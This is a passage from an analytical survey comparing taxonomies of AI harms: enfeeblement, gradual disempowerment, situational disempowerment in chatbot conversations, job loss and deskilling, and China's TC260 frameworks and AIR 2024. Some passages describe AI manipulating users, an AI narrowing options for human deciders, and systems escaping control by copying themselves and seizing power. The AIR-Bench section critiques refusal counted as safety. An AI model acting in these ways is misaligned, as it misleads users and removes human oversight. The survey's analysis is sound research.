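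A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika, with Thomas Woodside, described enfeeblement again in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The account is very similar and makes the same comparison with the film *WALL-E*, in which machines look after helpless humans. It also usefully distinguishes enfeeblement from poverty, since a society could provide for everyone who had lost their job and still gradually become dependent on machines.

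PromptRiskDB's list of entries for loss of agency includes the 2022 paper but not the 2023 one, most likely because of how the papers are organized. Slattery's team copied out each document's categories and subcategories. Enfeeblement was a named hazard in the 2022 paper, but in the 2023 paper it was a paragraph about the automated economy, inside a chapter on competition to build AI, so there was probably no separate entry to code. As a result, only the 2022 paper adds to the count, although both papers describe the same harm and share two authors.

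The 2023 paper also discusses delegation in its treatment of war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had been in charge of the response, there might have been nobody to overrule the mistake. Someone classifying risks could fairly call that a loss of human agency, although the paper presents it as a danger of an arms race.

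### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Enfeeblement depends on people losing skills. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose its influence even if people stayed as capable as they are now, because being capable is of little use when something else is cheaper and better. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
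2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also need their labour and thought.
3. If AI systems supply the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and economies, states and cultures may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI could pursue the rewards more effectively.
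5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can spread. A company with more economic power can influence the laws that govern it, for example, and gain more economic power as a result.
6. If enough of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the worst case they cannot secure what they need to survive.

In this account, nobody has to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the risk from the familiar worry that AI will concentrate power in a small group of people, which the repository calls power centralization, because here power could pass to AI systems at everyone's expense.

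They also describe a milder and a more severe version. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through welfare payments or shares in AI companies, but have less say in economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy. The milder version would be easy to miss in economic statistics, since growth could be high throughout.

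One objection is that new technology has usually made people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic while a person decides what to calculate, but AI may be able to do both.

It is reasonable to expect that people would notice their loss of agency and stop it. The counterargument is that the obvious remedies depend on the systems under pressure. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Resistance would therefore be difficult, but it could still succeed, since governments have regulated rich industries before.

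The third step is probably the most doubtful. Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote, which suggests that political influence can outlast economic usefulness. But retired people live in states that still depend on other people's work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to judge how much this dependence matters, because nobody has seen a society without it.

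*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. But a society whose institutions were falling apart might not be able to keep building data centres and chip factories. This is less of a problem for relative disempowerment, in which the economy thrives.

### RAND's model of who can decide

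Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. Moon and Boudreaux, two researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, have since proposed some in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). Their model measures who has the power to settle collective decisions. This is narrower than Boudreaux's description of agency in a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), as a capacity people need in order to set and pursue any other goal.

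Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. A coalition is "decisive" if its members can settle the outcome whenever they all agree. A decisive coalition is "minimal" if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

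AI can reduce human agency in three ways in the model. People can lose their roles in decisions, AI systems can gain decision-making power, or AI systems can determine which options reach the people who decide. Here is how each would affect an invented hospital committee that chooses drugs by majority vote:

| Committee | Size of a minimal coalition | Number of minimal coalitions | Number with only human members |
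|---|---|---|---|
| Five doctors | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| The hospital removes two doctors | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The hospital keeps all five doctors and gives two AI systems a vote | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Five doctors vote on a shortlist drawn up by an AI system | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Adding two AI systems makes the minimal coalitions larger, but only 5 of the 35 consist entirely of doctors, so the larger size can wrongly suggest that power is shared more widely. When an AI system shortlists the drugs, a drug it leaves off can't win even if all five doctors want it, so the doctors are no longer decisive for that choice. An observer who counts only votes on the listed drugs would miss this, because the shortlist leaves all of those numbers unchanged.

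Moon and Boudreaux derive from the structure of the model an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This condition can be met without AI. A human dictator would meet it, and so would a committee whose members must all agree on everything, because its only decisive coalition is the whole committee. The end state therefore indicates a loss of *human* agency only when combined with the measure of who belongs to the coalition. The model describes complete erosion but does not predict that it will happen.

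The model concerns the power to decide, so it fits delegation and collective disempowerment best. It would be a poor way to detect manipulation, because if a chatbot misled all five doctors about a drug, the committee's coalitions would stay the same.

Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track the human share of these coalitions over time, because each change alone may not look alarming. They also recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and military decisions, and checks on whether an organisation could still return decisions to people if it needed to. These checks also concern dependence, because an organisation can return a decision to people only if somebody still knows how to make it.

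### Disempowerment in a single conversation

In 2026 researchers also began to use "disempowerment" for a much smaller-scale harm to individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?*. Claude is an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They looked for "situational disempowerment". A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

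Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is worthless scrub, which distorts a belief. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they otherwise would not, which distorts a value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment that does not express their view, and they send it anyway.

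This definition excludes several things that other taxonomies count as loss of agency. Losing a skill does not qualify by itself, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. Nor does deferring to someone else, which people sometimes choose to do. Sharma and colleagues also separate disempowerment from reduced agency, because a person can act very effectively on values that somebody else has pressed on them. A crosswalk that links their term to "loss of agency" should therefore grade the match as "related" at most.

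The researchers could rarely observe users' values or what users did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average, which makes the harm hard to identify by asking users whether they are satisfied.

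Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean the loss of power itself, which Sharma and colleagues describe as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the situational disempowerment in their study of Claude. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both papers. Situational disempowerment doesn't depend on how much power a person has. A prime minister who believes a chatbot's false account of a crisis is situationally disempowered, while a prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values is empowered in this sense.

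They do suggest how one could lead to the other. Before AI systems fully replace people, teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone. If the assistants distort their human teammates' judgement, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values even while humans are still doing it. This is a hypothesis about the future, and the conversations don't test it.

Some writers use the word for all of this at once. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies "disempowerment" to one person's loss of agency, to people who force their will on others, and to humanity's inability to steer its future. As a statement of concern that is reasonable, but a category that broad would tell a coder very little about who had lost what. The terms compare as follows:

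| Term | Where it appears | Sense | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | The MIT repository | Mainly delegation and dependence | People lose control over decisions or the ability to make them |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Dependence and manipulation | Chatbot users lose sound judgement or private information |
| Human autonomy and integrity harms | Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | Manipulation, dependence, and control over likeness and work | Users lose free choices or skills; artists and others lose control over their work or image |
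| Self-actualisation harms | *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | Manipulation, dependence and collective disempowerment | Users lose the direction of their lives; communities lose self-determination |
| Autonomy | Abercrombie and colleagues | Ability to decide, and control over identity and work | People and organisations lose informed choices, their identity or their intellectual property |
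| Enfeeblement | Hendrycks and Mazeika; *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Dependence leading to collective disempowerment | Humanity loses know-how and then the ability to govern itself |
| Gradual disempowerment | Kulveit and colleagues | Collective disempowerment | Humanity loses influence over economies, cultures and states |
| Erosion of human agency | Moon and Boudreaux | Delegation and collective disempowerment | People lose the power to settle collective decisions |
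| Situational disempowerment | Sharma and colleagues | Mainly manipulation, including unintended distortion | One user loses accurate beliefs, authentic judgements or actions that fit their values |

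## Where do taxonomies put job loss and worse work?

AI can harm workers in several ways besides taking their jobs. A magazine publisher, for example, might dismiss its proofreaders and let software set the pace for the remaining editors, while the owners keep the savings. An image generator might replace the illustrators whose drawings helped train it. The editors, who would now mostly approve AI-written drafts, might gradually forget how to write their own. Contractors in another country might label violent pictures for low pay so that the generator does not produce such images.

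The example contains six harms: fewer jobs, worse jobs, unequal gains, devalued creative work, lost skill and exploited data workers. Taxonomies tend to put these in different categories. The MIT repository, for instance, puts job loss with inequality, devalued creative work in its own subdomain, and lost skill under loss of agency. A 2023 taxonomy by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, is an exception, at least in name. According to PromptRiskDB, it has a category called "Labor Manipulation, Theft, and Displacement".

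Researchers also study these harms separately. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a report on gig workers in India, lists at least eight strands of research on AI and work, including job displacement, skills, discrimination, and algorithmic management (software that assigns, prices, rates and monitors work). A taxonomy built from published research is likely to have the same divisions.

### Lost jobs, biased hiring and data workers

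*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) draws on 172 articles and other documents to sort harms into five main categories. Representational harms are stereotypes and other demeaning portrayals. Allocative harms occur when a system withholds opportunities or resources from disadvantaged groups. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Interpersonal harms include abuse and loss of agency, and societal harms affect whole economies, cultures and political systems.

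Under this scheme, a woman who misses out on a job because a hiring tool ranks men higher has suffered an allocative harm, while a woman who loses her job to automation is part of a societal harm, "technological unemployment". One reason to separate the two cases is that the hiring tool treats people unequally, which its developer might be able to correct. An employer that automates a whole department may treat everyone in it the same, so a category for unequal treatment would not cover their job losses.

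The boundary is less clear for creative work. Shelby and colleagues classify an artist's lost income as allocative harm and damage to the creative economy as societal harm, although the damage to the economy is largely the combined losses of many artists. People who make videos for a living can also suffer a third kind, interpersonal harm, if they lose some control over their work by toning it down to stay visible on a platform.

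Shelby and colleagues list "increased labor" as a quality-of-service harm, meaning the extra effort people make when a product works badly for them. In one study they cite, speech recognition got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, so some users changed how they talked. Counting this heading as coverage of working conditions would be a jingle error (treating two things as the same because they share a name).

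Shelby and colleagues also describe deskilling as a form of technological unemployment, which is odd, because people can lose their skills and keep their jobs. Employment makes up only part of one subcategory, perhaps because of how they searched for sources. Their initial search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" but no word for work, so they could have found many studies of automation only through citations or their own knowledge.

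*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) divides the same harms into those an evaluator can examine in an AI system before anyone decides what to use it for and those that show up only in society. Developers' treatment of data workers is in the first group because it doesn't depend on the product's eventual use. An evaluator can check the workers' pay, breaks and access to counselling before release. Unemployment is in the second group, under "Labor and Creativity".

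The two schemes compare as follows:

| Harm | Shelby and colleagues | Solaiman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | Societal | Labor and creativity |
| Worse jobs | Societal | Labor and creativity, through changes in pay |
| Unequal gains | Societal and allocative | Labor and creativity; gaps between countries and institutions are under ecosystem and environment |
| Devalued creative work | Allocative and societal | Labor and creativity |
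| Lost skill | Societal | Labor and creativity; overreliance is under trustworthiness and autonomy |
| Exploited data workers | Societal | The technical system |

Solaiman and colleagues put more of the harms under one heading, "Labor and Creativity", which includes illustrators who lost commissions. They cover data workers, such as the contractors who labelled the pictures, elsewhere.

### Starting from job tasks

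Both schemes start from what researchers and other experts had already discussed. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, by La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, starts from the work itself. Its subject is AI agents, systems that can take a series of actions towards a goal with some independence. The researchers built their taxonomy in four steps:

1. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks in 209 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. One task is an acute care nurse's diagnosis of conditions that could quickly become dangerous.
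2. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for up to five things that could go wrong if an AI agent took on or assisted with each task. It produced 8,356 scenarios and labelled each for severity and for whether the agent replaced the worker or helped.
3. They had 45 workers in ten occupations rate scenarios from their own jobs, and a second language model rate all 8,356.
4. They added 222 real workplace incidents and 11 failures from a study of AI agents, sorted everything into an existing taxonomy, and created new categories for whatever did not fit.

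The existing taxonomy came from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, in which Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 reported incidents. They warn that incident databases record single events, so harms that build up over months or years rarely appear. A database may record an AI company's use of an artist's pictures, for example, but not the slow fall in what clients will pay artists. Generated scenarios can include such gradual harms before anyone reports them.

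The finished taxonomy has 15 categories in four groups: errors by agents, risks to people, risks to organisations and risks to society. These are some of the categories:

| Category | Scenarios | Share of all scenarios | Agent helps a worker | Agent replaces a worker | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 2,558 | 30.6% | 69% | 31% | 88% |
| Capability erosion | 1,782 | 21.3% | 97% | 3% | 21% |
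| Operational failures | 744 | 8.9% | 17% | 83% | 60% |
| Financial losses | 485 | 5.8% | 9% | 91% | 70% |
| Psychological and social risks | 339 | 4.1% | 88% | 12% | 25% |
| Employment displacement | 82 | 1.0% | 1% | 99% | 93% |

Erroneous actions are mostly cases where an agent misreads a situation or gives bad advice, often to a person who then acts on it. Capability erosion is mostly about oversight rather than the loss of a craft. In 1,420 of its 1,782 scenarios, workers stop checking what the agent produces or judging it for themselves. Many of these would probably fall under loss of agency or overreliance in the MIT repository. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise treats deskilling and workers' loss of confidence in their own expertise as breakdowns in how people and AI work together. A category like that fits the editors who forget how to write much better than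 it fits the proofreaders who were dismissed.

### What the scenarios can show

The workers gave the scenarios an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.94 for how well they matched the task. These are good scores, but the 450 evaluations cover only 100 scenarios, just over 1% of the total, because La Malfa and colleagues drew ten scenarios for each occupation and gave the same ten to every worker in it. The second language model rated the rest higher for plausibility, at 4.81.

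Plausible scenarios may still be rare, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that their percentages describe only their own collection, not how often anything happens at work. They also say that the choice of tasks, the wording of the prompt and the model may have influenced the pattern. The category on geopolitical and security risks contains no generated scenarios and exists because of the real incidents, which suggests that the model missed some kinds of risk.

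The low figure for employment displacement, 1%, is probably a product of the method too, so it is weak evidence of how important job loss is. A language model asked what could go wrong when an agent reconciles invoices will list wrong totals before job losses. La Malfa and colleagues give this explanation for the small number of scenarios about harm to society, and it fits job loss equally well.

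### Replacing workers and assisting them

La Malfa and colleagues distinguish automation, where an agent does a task without the worker, from augmentation, where it helps the worker do the task. In their scenarios, automation mostly harms the organisation, through lost money, interrupted operations and damaged reputation, while augmentation mostly harms the worker, through lost skill and stress. For automation, they recommend records of what the agent did and ways to stop it. For augmentation, they recommend regular skill checks and a protected right for the worker to overrule the agent.

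Augmentation may be better than automation for workers' jobs but not for their skills, since 97% of the capability erosion scenarios involve an agent that helps. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's taxonomy has a subcategory called "Job Automation Instead of Augmentation", which implies the common view that augmentation is the responsible choice and leaves workers better off.

Automation is linked to job loss partly by definition, because an agent that replaces a worker on a task threatens that worker's job. But AI that assists workers can also eliminate jobs, for example if three editors with AI can do the work of five. Only one of the 82 displacement scenarios is classified under augmentation, so the collection barely covers this possibility.

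Workplaces also mix AI that replaces workers with AI that assists them, as La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge. An agent might handle routine insurance claims alone and draft replies to the difficult ones for a person to finish. Solaiman and colleagues mention the same difficulty with a proposed tax on automation, which would require officials to distinguish technology that saves labour from technology that makes workers more productive.

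Lost skills and lost jobs also differ in where they arise. La Malfa and colleagues recorded whether each risk arises in the technical system, in people's interaction with it, or in the wider organisation and society. They place 91% of capability erosion risks in the interaction and 96% of employment displacement risks in the wider setting. These three levels come from Weidinger and colleagues, who also place labour market effects at the widest level. Someone watching an editor use an AI assistant might notice the editor's skills fading, but could not tell from that how many editors the industry will employ.

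### Ten earlier classifications

La Malfa and colleagues compared their 15 categories with ten earlier classifications, including the MIT repository and the one by Shelby and colleagues. For each category, they recorded a full match, a partial match or no match.

Harms to people were the best covered. Of the ten classifications, nine had a full match for discriminatory outcomes, seven for physical risks, and six for psychological and social risks. Risks to organisations were the least covered. No classification had a full match for operational or strategic failures, and eight omitted operational failures altogether. Only two had a full match for erroneous actions, the largest category in the scenarios.

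This gap concerns employers more than workers, since an operational failure might be a day's lost production, which harms staff only indirectly. The gap exists partly because Shelby and colleagues set out to classify harms to people and communities, not a company's lost output. The comparison also cannot show what its starting taxonomy lacks, a limit it shares with the crosswalk that starts from the Eticas categories.

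La Malfa and colleagues describe the MIT repository as one of two classifications built specifically for AI agents, although it covers AI risks in general. This discrepancy calls for some caution about the matching.

They also tested whether their categories were easier to use. Twenty-six workers each sorted five scenarios with three taxonomies: the new one, Li and colleagues', and the MIT repository's. The new taxonomy scored 5.75 out of 7 for ease of use, against 5.46 for Li and colleagues'. Workers found a fitting category for about 127 of the 130 scenarios with the new taxonomy and 125 or 126 with the others. These differences were small. But with the MIT repository, 52% of workers' choices fell into one category, for AI system safety, failures and limitations. One family doctor, sorting a case of wrongly prescribed medication, found that the repository emphasized the technical failure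 over the danger to the patient.

### Is losing a job to AI a harm?

Suppose an insurer replaces 200 claims handlers with an AI system. This could fall into any of three categories, depending on how it is described.

The simplest approach is to treat the lost jobs as a harm in themselves. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* lists "Job Loss and Economic Insecurity" among harms to people, near fraud and loss of money. La Malfa and colleagues put employment displacement among their risks to people. The reasoning is that a handler who loses an income and an occupation is worse off even if the economy grows. This view implies a category for harm to individuals, in which all 200 dismissals count.

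Some of the 200 may find better jobs within a month. Abercrombie and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty with a narrower category, "livelihood loss", which requires that people lose the ability to support themselves. They put it under financial and business harm, and they put loss of the right to work under human rights. Their definition of livelihood loss lists natural disasters, falling demand and rising costs as causes but does not mention automation, so a coder would have to decide whether a dismissed claims handler belongs there.

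Alternatively, a taxonomy can treat displacement as a hazard that leads to other harms, and classify it under those harms, such as inequality, concentrated power or social disruption. An entry from the MIT repository, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Labor Market Disruption and Economic Displacement*, describes one path in which automation puts people out of work faster than they can retrain, welfare systems cannot cope, and the economy becomes unstable. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment describes another, in which losing work leads to losing political influence.

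Whoever builds a taxonomy chooses where the path from hazard to harm ends. The repository files the entry on economic instability under inequality and employment quality, so the instability is not counted separately. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes workers losing awareness of what is going on, then their skills, and ultimately their jobs. In that sequence, lost skill would be the hazard and job loss the harm.

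Many economists would call job displacement an ordinary adjustment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, argues that the main concern for workers is how AI will change the value of their expertise, and that its effect on the total number of jobs matters less. The report cites an earlier forecast by the researchers Frey and Osborne, who gave four lines of work, including payroll and tax preparation, at least a 97% probability of computerization. US employment in the group grew by 19% over the next seven years.

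If job displacement is an economic adjustment, a taxonomy doesn't need to classify it as a harm, although it might need to classify falling pay or devalued skills that way. Solaiman and colleagues use the subheading "Economy and Labor Market", which fits this view because it names something to measure without calling it a harm. They leave open whether AI will create jobs or displace workers on a large scale.

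The payroll and tax example is a good reason to distrust forecasts about single occupations. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do many kinds of office work at once, since people who lose one office job might find the others automated too. Growth in total employment also does not help a claims handler who cannot find another job. The adjustment view is therefore most convincing about whole economies, while the effects on individuals best support the view that job loss is a harm in itself.

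People who classify job loss as a harm can still disagree about whether it has happened. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Second Workforce* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 review by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The review found that large-scale displacement was limited, and that workers were saving a few per cent of their hours without a measured effect on earnings or employment. In an accompanying brief, the ILO warns against treating measures of exposure, meaning how much of a job AI could do, as predictions of job loss. Such measures can also be mistaken for counts of lost jobs. For example, *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* quotes an ILO estimate that 75 million jobs, or 2.3% of employment, are at risk of automation because of high exposure to generative AI.

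Abercrombie and colleagues ask coders to mark a harm as actual if public sources explicitly state that it has occurred, and as potential if those sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. By that rule, a news report that the 200 claims handlers can no longer support themselves would make their loss of livelihood an actual harm, while an estimate of 75 million exposed jobs would be evidence of a potential harm at most.

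## What counts as harm to social order?

The term "social order" has two meanings in taxonomies of AI risk. It can mean the working of a society's shared institutions, together with the trust and cohesion they depend on. It can also mean a stability that the state protects, so that whatever disturbs it counts as a harm. Many events would damage order in both senses, but two of these four invented cases would not:

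| Case | Damages institutions, trust or cohesion? | Disturbs stability? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos of empty cash machines start a run on healthy banks | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems put a third of office workers out of work within two years | Probably | Yes |
| Residents use AI to translate and spread true reports of corruption, and crowds call on the mayor to resign | No | Yes |
| A government fills social media with AI-generated citizens who praise it | Yes | No |

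The residents are holding an official to account, as public institutions are supposed to allow, but a police chief could still record a disturbance. The fake citizens might keep the streets quiet, but they could leave real citizens unable to tell what their neighbours think.

### China's framework of 2024

China's official *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, uses "social order" in more than one way. It lists 26 risks in two classes. Inherent risks, such as biased training data, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from its use and fall into four groups: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical.

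One of the three ethical risks is "challenging traditional social order". The entry is a single sentence, which describes roughly this sequence:

1. AI changes the tools of production and the relations of production, a Marxist term for who owns productive property and who works for whom.
2. Traditional industries restructure faster.
3. "Traditional views on employment, fertility, and education" change.
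4. The traditional social order becomes less stable.

This entry is about how people work, raise families and learn. It does not mention protest or politics, or identify anyone responsible for the harm. It covers views on employment but not unemployment. It is unclear which changes in views would be harmful. If AI tutors helped more girls finish school and they later chose to have smaller families, that would change traditional views on both education and fertility, and many people would welcome it.

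The other two ethical risks are worsening discrimination, including a wider "intelligence divide" between regions, and AI becoming uncontrollable, where systems acquire resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. Fertility and a machine takeover are very different concerns, but they may share a heading because both would affect a whole society and the 2024 framework has no separate class for effects on that scale.

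"Social order" appears again under cognitive risks, in an entry on "cognitive warfare". Here someone uses AI to spread fake news or extremist content and to interfere in another country's internal affairs, social system and social order. The entry also mentions threats to that country's sovereignty. Two related phrases appear in other groups:

| Group | Phrase | What is at risk | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
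| Ethical | "Traditional social order" | Customary ways of working, having children and learning | Economic change that nobody directs |
| Cognitive | "Social order" | A country's social and political system | Deliberate propaganda or interference |
| Real-world | "Socioeconomic security and stability" | Services such as finance, energy and transport | Errors, improper use or outside attacks |
| Cyberspace | "Ideological security" | Not defined | False or otherwise harmful AI-generated content |

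In the ethical entry, "social order" means something closer to shared institutions, though ones valued for being traditional and stable. In the cognitive entry, it means something closer to stability that the state protects. A researcher who searched the framework for "social order" and counted both entries as one risk would make a jingle error, which is treating different things as the same because they share a name.

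The framework pairs its risks with technical measures, which fit the cognitive entry much better than the ethical one. For cognitive risks, TC260 recommends detecting untruthful output, limiting the profiling of users and developing better tests for AI-generated content. For ethical risks, it recommends filtering training data to prevent discrimination, and emergency controls for AI systems in key sectors. Neither of the measures against ethical risks would affect how people think about having children, and it is hard to imagine a technical measure that would.

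### What changed in version 2.0

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and added a third class, "derivative" risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes these as the broader effects of large-scale AI adoption on society and the environment. (Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* credits version 1.0 with the same three classes, but the 2024 text has only two.)

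The framework now has a separate entry for labour displacement. It states that "the value of labor as a production factor is diminished" and that demand for traditional labour therefore falls significantly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, quotes this passage and calls the 2024 reference to labour brief and ambiguous.

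The entry on social order also survives. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, quotes it in nearly the same words, with "childbirth" in place of "fertility". The changes from 2024 to 2025 look like this:

| Harm | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling demand for labour | No entry of its own | Derivative |
| Changed views on employment, childbirth and education | Ethical | Derivative |
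| Weaker ability to learn, research and create independently | No entry | Derivative |
| Emotional dependence on human-like AI products | No entry | Derivative |
| AI escaping human control | Ethical | Derivative |
| Strain on electricity, land and water | No entry | Derivative |

Employment therefore appears twice, once as demand for workers and once as a traditional view that AI upends. If young people stop expecting a stable career because employers have stopped offering one, a coder classifying the harm could choose either entry. Education has the same problem. A student who can no longer write an essay without AI has lost an ability, a harm that other taxonomies call dependence or deskilling, while one who decides that essays are pointless has changed their view of education.

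The entry on emotional dependence describes users who become attached to an AI product, which then shapes their behaviour. The MIT repository would probably put this under overreliance, in its human-computer interaction domain, while the Chinese framework lists it among effects on society. A harm that begins with one person and one chatbot can therefore count as personal or social, depending on whether a taxonomy classifies harms by where they start or how far they spread.

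Version 2.0 gives more attention to loss of control. Its entry on this risk says that sudden leaps in AI systems' intelligence cannot be ruled out, and that such systems might compete with people for control. Version 2.0 also adds a governance principle on preventing loss of control, and an appendix says that people should retain the final decision at critical stages. That requirement also protects human agency when decisions are delegated to AI. For example, if a hospital requires doctors to approve each treatment, people keep the final decision even when there is no risk of its AI system seizing power.

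Version 2.0 also introduces five grades of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on what an AI system is for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as fairly high-level, and regulators are supposed to adapt it to their own sectors. These factors suit a particular application, since a medical system used in a thousand hospitals should rank above the same system used in one. They suit the risk to traditional social order less well, because a hundred low-risk products might together change a country's views on childbirth even though no single application does.

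The current edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), keeps the three classes. Its English contents page calls the third class "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures, although the Chinese term, *yansheng*, is the same in both. Readers of the English could easily think there are four classes. The preface also raises a newer worry about control, that self-improving AI systems may develop faster than people can foresee or manage.

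None of the three editions is binding law. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct.

### "Disrupting Social Order" in AIR 2024

China's binding rules use the idea of social order differently, as *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) shows. Its taxonomy draws on eight government documents, five from China, two from the EU and one from the United States, and on 16 policies from nine AI companies. The research team read every document line by line and extracted 314 specific risks, which they grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then four. They did not use language models for any of the analysis.

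One of the 45 is "Disrupting Social Order". It falls under political usage, within societal risks, and its specific risks include subverting state authority and damaging state interests. It appears only in the Chinese rules and in the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that have to follow those rules. Neither the EU documents nor the US one contains it.

This category concerns stability that the state protects. It has little in common with the framework's "challenging traditional social order", despite the similar names and shared country of origin. AIR 2024 was finished three months before version 1.0 of the framework came out, so its category could not have reflected the framework's entry on employment, fertility and education. A crosswalk from AIR 2024 to the framework should map this category to cognitive warfare, but the match is only partial because a citizen can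 oppose the government without any foreign involvement.

AIR 2024 has a separate category for "Deterring Democratic Participation", which includes discouraging people from voting and misleading them about who is allowed to vote. This is closer to EU and US rules. Among the companies, only OpenAI covered this category, in its 2024 policy. The AIR 2024 category closest to social cohesion is "Sowing Division".

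Harm to workers falls under yet another group, economic harm. The category "Disempowering Workers" has four parts: undermining workers' rights, worsening job quality, encouraging undue surveillance and causing harmful disruption to the workforce. All four come from a US executive order of October 2023. None of the company policies, EU documents or Chinese documents covers them.

The apparent contrast in June 2024 between an American concern with harm to workers and a Chinese concern with harm to social order was partly a result of which documents the team had read. Most of the Chinese documents were rules for online services, which are unlikely to cover unemployment. By September 2025, the Chinese framework had its own entry on falling demand for labour.

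The company policies have a similar limit. They list what users may not do with a product, and an employer can replace half its staff with a chatbot without breaking any of those rules. This explains why the policies omit job losses better than it explains why they omit surveillance, which a policy could prohibit as a use.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* says the EU, the United States and China share seven risk categories, but it names ten, including privacy violations, discrimination and automated decision-making. None of the ten is about social order, elections or jobs. Automated decision-making does overlap with loss of agency, at least when an AI system decides whether someone gets a loan or a school place. The three governments therefore had more in common on decisions about individuals than on the condition of society.

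### When a category becomes a test

Governments may prohibit things that are not harmful. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* lists "undermining national unity" as a risk, but it describes Chinese efforts to make companies avoid this and some of the other listed risks as censorship. A paper can consistently record a rule and object to it, but using the resulting list to measure safety is a problem.

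*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turns the 314 risks into 5,694 test prompts for language models. A model scores 1 for refusing a prompt, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 0 for helping. The main measure of safety is the share of prompts refused. The tests cover social order, democratic participation and sowing division, none of which were covered by three earlier sets of tests.

For example, one user might ask for a leaflet that gives voters the wrong election date, and another might ask for a leaflet arguing for free elections in a one-party state whose law treats such arguments as subversion. If the test included both requests, a model would get the same credit for refusing either one. A supporter of democracy would want it to refuse the first and help with the second.

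Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that jurisdictions have different requirements and that refusing everything may not be ideal. They also publish a score for each category, so readers can ignore any category they reject. The overall average is harder to defend, because it treats a higher refusal rate as better in every category.

### Social order under other names

Many English-language taxonomies use several narrower terms instead of "social order". "Democratic processes" refers to procedures such as elections. "Social cohesion" refers to people's willingness to live and cooperate together. "Consensus reality", the term in the MIT repository's subdomain 3.2, refers to a shared set of facts. A country can have one without the others. An election might be well run even though the two sides detest each other, and neighbours might get on well while believing different things about a vaccine.

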